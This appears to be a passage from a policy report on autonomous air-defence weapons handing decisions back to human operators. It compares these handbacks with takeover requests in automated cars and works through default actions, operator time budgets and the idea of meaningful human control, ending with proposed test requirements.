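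An enemy could use decoys or jamming to provoke handbacks when the crew was already busy, whereas roadworks are not timed to catch a driver unprepared. After repeated false requests, operators might also learn to dismiss the next one. If the enemy knew that the weapon held fire when nobody answered, they could get past it by overloading the crew. If the weapon fired when nobody answered, they could use decoys to make it waste its missiles.

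Training cannot fully solve this problem. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) calls vulnerability to adversaries a design problem, not an operator problem, and argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a weapon is in service.

### What the weapon should do if nobody answers

A Level 3 car stops if the driver does not respond to a takeover request. Stopping can be dangerous, and so can braking for no reason. Cummings reports that half of the self-driving car crashes in a 2023 Californian dataset may have involved false detections, with other vehicles running into the back of cars that had braked suddenly. Stopping is still usually a reasonable default for a car, but no single action is as widely suitable for weapons.

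| Situation | Default that seems safer | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| An attack on a depot that can wait | Hold fire | The chance to attack may pass |
| An unidentified aircraft that shows no sign of attacking | Hold fire, keep tracking and alert another operator | A hostile aircraft gets closer |
| A missile heading for a crewed ship | Fire, if a commander has authorised this in advance within narrow limits | The "missile" is a friendly or civilian aircraft |
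| A missile heading for empty ground | Hold fire | The predicted point of impact is wrong |

These defaults are inferences. The last one resembles a practice that Van Wuytswinkel and Anderson describe in *An Operator's View on the Hypersonic Threat*, in which defenders protect chosen places and deliberately let through missiles headed elsewhere. The two officers warn that this may be an unacceptable risk if a missile could be carrying a nuclear warhead, and that it is harder to predict where manoeuvring missiles will hit.

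A simple calculation shows why the third default is so hard to set. Let p be the probability that an object is a missile, L the number of people the missile would kill, and F the number of people aboard if it is a harmless aircraft. If an interceptor is equally likely to hit either, firing saves more lives than holding fire when:

p × L > (1 − p) × F, or p > F / (F + L)

If the missile would kill 40 people and the aircraft might be a jet with two people aboard, the threshold is 2/42, or about 5%. If the aircraft might be an airliner carrying 200, the threshold is 200/240, or 83%. A default that suits airspace without civilian traffic could therefore be disastrous near an air route. In 1988, the crew of the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after a confusing display gave them the impression that it was descending towards the ship. (The law does not let a commander decide by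 counting lives alone.)

Waiting for an operator does less harm if a later shot is still possible. Atkinson and Kress note that defenders may get only one chance to engage a short-range rocket but several against a long-range missile.

Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) argue against imposing the same form of human control on every autonomous weapon. They think milder control may be enough for certain defensive systems, such as those used against incoming rockets. *Meaningful human command* (2023) addresses the problem with instructions set before deployment, which it calls advance control directives. A commander could use one to choose the default while there is still time to think. Under Directive 3000.09, however, a default to fire would have to be an action allowed within the weapon's limits.

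### A missile 20 km away

Suppose a defence system detects a missile 20 km away, closing at 300 m/s. The missile will arrive in 20,000 / 300, or about 67 seconds. Assume the interceptor takes 5 seconds to launch, flies at an average of 1,000 m/s and has to hit the missile at least 5 km away.

| Step | Time used | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| The system detects the missile | | 66.7 s |
| It tracks the missile and tries to classify it | 10 s | 56.7 s |
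| The request reaches the operator and the answer returns | 3 s | 53.7 s |
| The interceptor launches and flies 5 km | 10 s | 43.7 s |
| The missile's last 5 km, which come too late for an interception | 16.7 s | 27.0 s |

The operator therefore has 27 seconds, about 40% of the apparent warning time. If the crew wants time to fire a second interceptor after seeing the first one miss, it has to fire the first much earlier. With 5 seconds to assess the result, the first interception has to happen 9.5 km away, which leaves the operator only 7.5 seconds.

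The next table subtracts three possible times for regaining understanding. The 15 seconds corresponds to the time most of the highly distracted drivers needed to check the mirror and speedometer, and the 40 seconds to the longest common estimate for steering to settle. Neither time was measured in weapon operators.

| Time needed to regain understanding | Left to decide, with one shot | Left to decide, with a second shot in reserve |
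|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 22 s | 2.5 s |
| 15 s | 12 s | −7.5 s |
| 40 s | −13 s | −32.5 s |

An operator who acted as soon as the request arrived could fire in time in every case. Whether the operator could also understand the situation depends on which row is correct, and no public data show which one is. *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Air and Missile Defense (AMD)* (Jones, Kress and colleagues, 2020) divides the available time among the steps of an engagement in a similar way. It models human decisions under low stress and full automation under high stress, but leaves the timing of human decisions to future work.

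The result also depends heavily on speed. At 600 m/s, the same assumptions leave the operator two seconds, so the handback would be pointless. A slow data link takes up time and also makes the picture out of date. Axios' *What self-driving cars can learn from military drones* (2026) describes a remote Waymo operator who told a car to turn left because the light looked yellow on the video, when it had already turned red. With a one-second delay, the missile in the example is 300 m closer than it appears.

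The attack on the US frigate Stark suggests that the assumed speed is realistic. According to Station HYPO, an Iraqi jet launched the first missile from 22.5 nautical miles (42 km) away, two minutes before impact, which implies an average speed of about 350 m/s. The jet had locked its radar onto the ship five minutes before the launch. The crew then missed the jet's turn towards the ship, and a lookout mistook the launch for something on the surface. The attack shows that useful warning can come before there is a missile to detect, although it did not involve a handback. A system that alerted its operator to the aircraft would give them far more time than one that alerted them only to the missile.

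### Meaningful human control, from weapons to cars

Some authors assess human involvement by asking whether people have "meaningful human control", an idea from the weapons debate. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, credit the British organisation Article 36 with putting it at the centre of that debate. Roff and Moyes (2016) explain in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* that "meaningful" control excludes a person pressing a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, without clarity or awareness.

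The phrase was popular but vague. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, turned it into two conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that matter to them. A weapon that identifies missiles by their descent can fail this condition when a friendly jet descends in the same way.
- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and recognises their own responsibility for its effects.

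Both conditions for meaningful control can be met without anyone acting at the last moment. A commander who understands a weapon and restricts its use to suitable circumstances may have such control, while an operator asked to do the impossible does not. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also describe how there can be no one who both understands a weapon and accepts responsibility for it. Programmers may know its limits but leave responsibility to the commanders, who accept it but overestimate what the weapon can do.

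The two philosophers then applied their conditions to automated driving. They argued that designers need to find out when drivers are able and motivated to do their part, which takeover experiments can help establish. They also suggested changing the surroundings, for example by giving automated cars separate lanes if they cannot deal safely with cyclists. The military equivalent would be to keep a weapon out of airspace that airliners use.

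*Gaps in the control of automated vehicles on roads* (Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues, 2020) applies the two conditions to the Uber crash in Arizona and two Tesla crashes, one into a lorry's trailer and one into a parked police car. All three cars failed the tracking condition because they did not brake suitably for what was ahead. The researchers also doubted that the drivers met the tracing condition, since people cannot reliably monitor a car that drives itself. They concluded that drivers were assigned more responsibility than they were able to fulfil. These were supervised systems, so the analysis does not directly cover a Level 3 handback.

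Liang and colleagues, citing later work by Calvert, say takeover time lasts until the driver assumes conscious control and "meaningful human control" begins. This endpoint seems too early if measurement stops at the first deliberate input, since drivers often understand the situation only later. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) describes a simulator study that combines drivers' behaviour with their own sense of control, which should test meaningful human control better than either alone.

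Policy has diverged from the philosophy. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) contrasts the Pentagon's demand for human judgement over the use of force with a US Department of Transportation policy that no longer assumed automated vehicles needed human control. A car can do without a driver if it can always stop safely, but whatever a weapon does by default still involves a choice about who might die.

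Cummings argues that people cannot provide this judgement during an engagement, because weapons move too fast for meaningful human oversight. She recommends "meaningful human certification", which requires rigorous testing before use, with physical tests as well as simulations. Her objection is convincing for the missile at 600 m/s, but not for an attack on a depot that can wait for hours. Certification would also have to cover any remaining handbacks, because testers cannot properly certify the weapon without including the person who receives its hardest decisions.

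### Requirements that testers could check

The following requirements are inferences from the driving and weapons evidence, not established standards.

| Inferred requirement | Reason | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Base the time limit on when operators understand the situation | People can respond before they understand | Pause a simulation and ask what the object is, what is uncertain and what the weapon will do next |
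| Do not request a decision when too little time remains | A hopeless request adds blame without adding control | Shorten the warning until the weapon should switch to its default |
| Show the default and the time left | Silence can mean either firing or holding fire | Ask operators what will happen if they do nothing |
| Keep other safeguards active during the handback | The Air France crew lost a protection when they took control | Enter a dangerous command just after a handback |
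| Limit how many decisions reach one person at once | Each request uses up time for the others | Return several tracks together and score every decision |
| Make handbacks hard to provoke | An enemy can choose the worst moment | Let a separate team use decoys and jamming against the crew |

The second requirement differs from a proposal by Igor Cherepinsky, who led an automated helicopter programme at Sikorsky. In the Breaking Defense article, he says that the computer would return tasks only after checking that the pilot was ready. That works if the helicopter can keep flying safely until then. A weapon that has reached its limit may be unable to wait, so it needs a default as well as a readiness check.

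Testers would also have to choose an acceptable failure rate. As in car tests, showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of operators fail would take 59 participants with no failures. The participants should be ordinary crew members near the end of a quiet shift, because testing the best operators shortly after a briefing would repeat the main weakness of the driving experiments.
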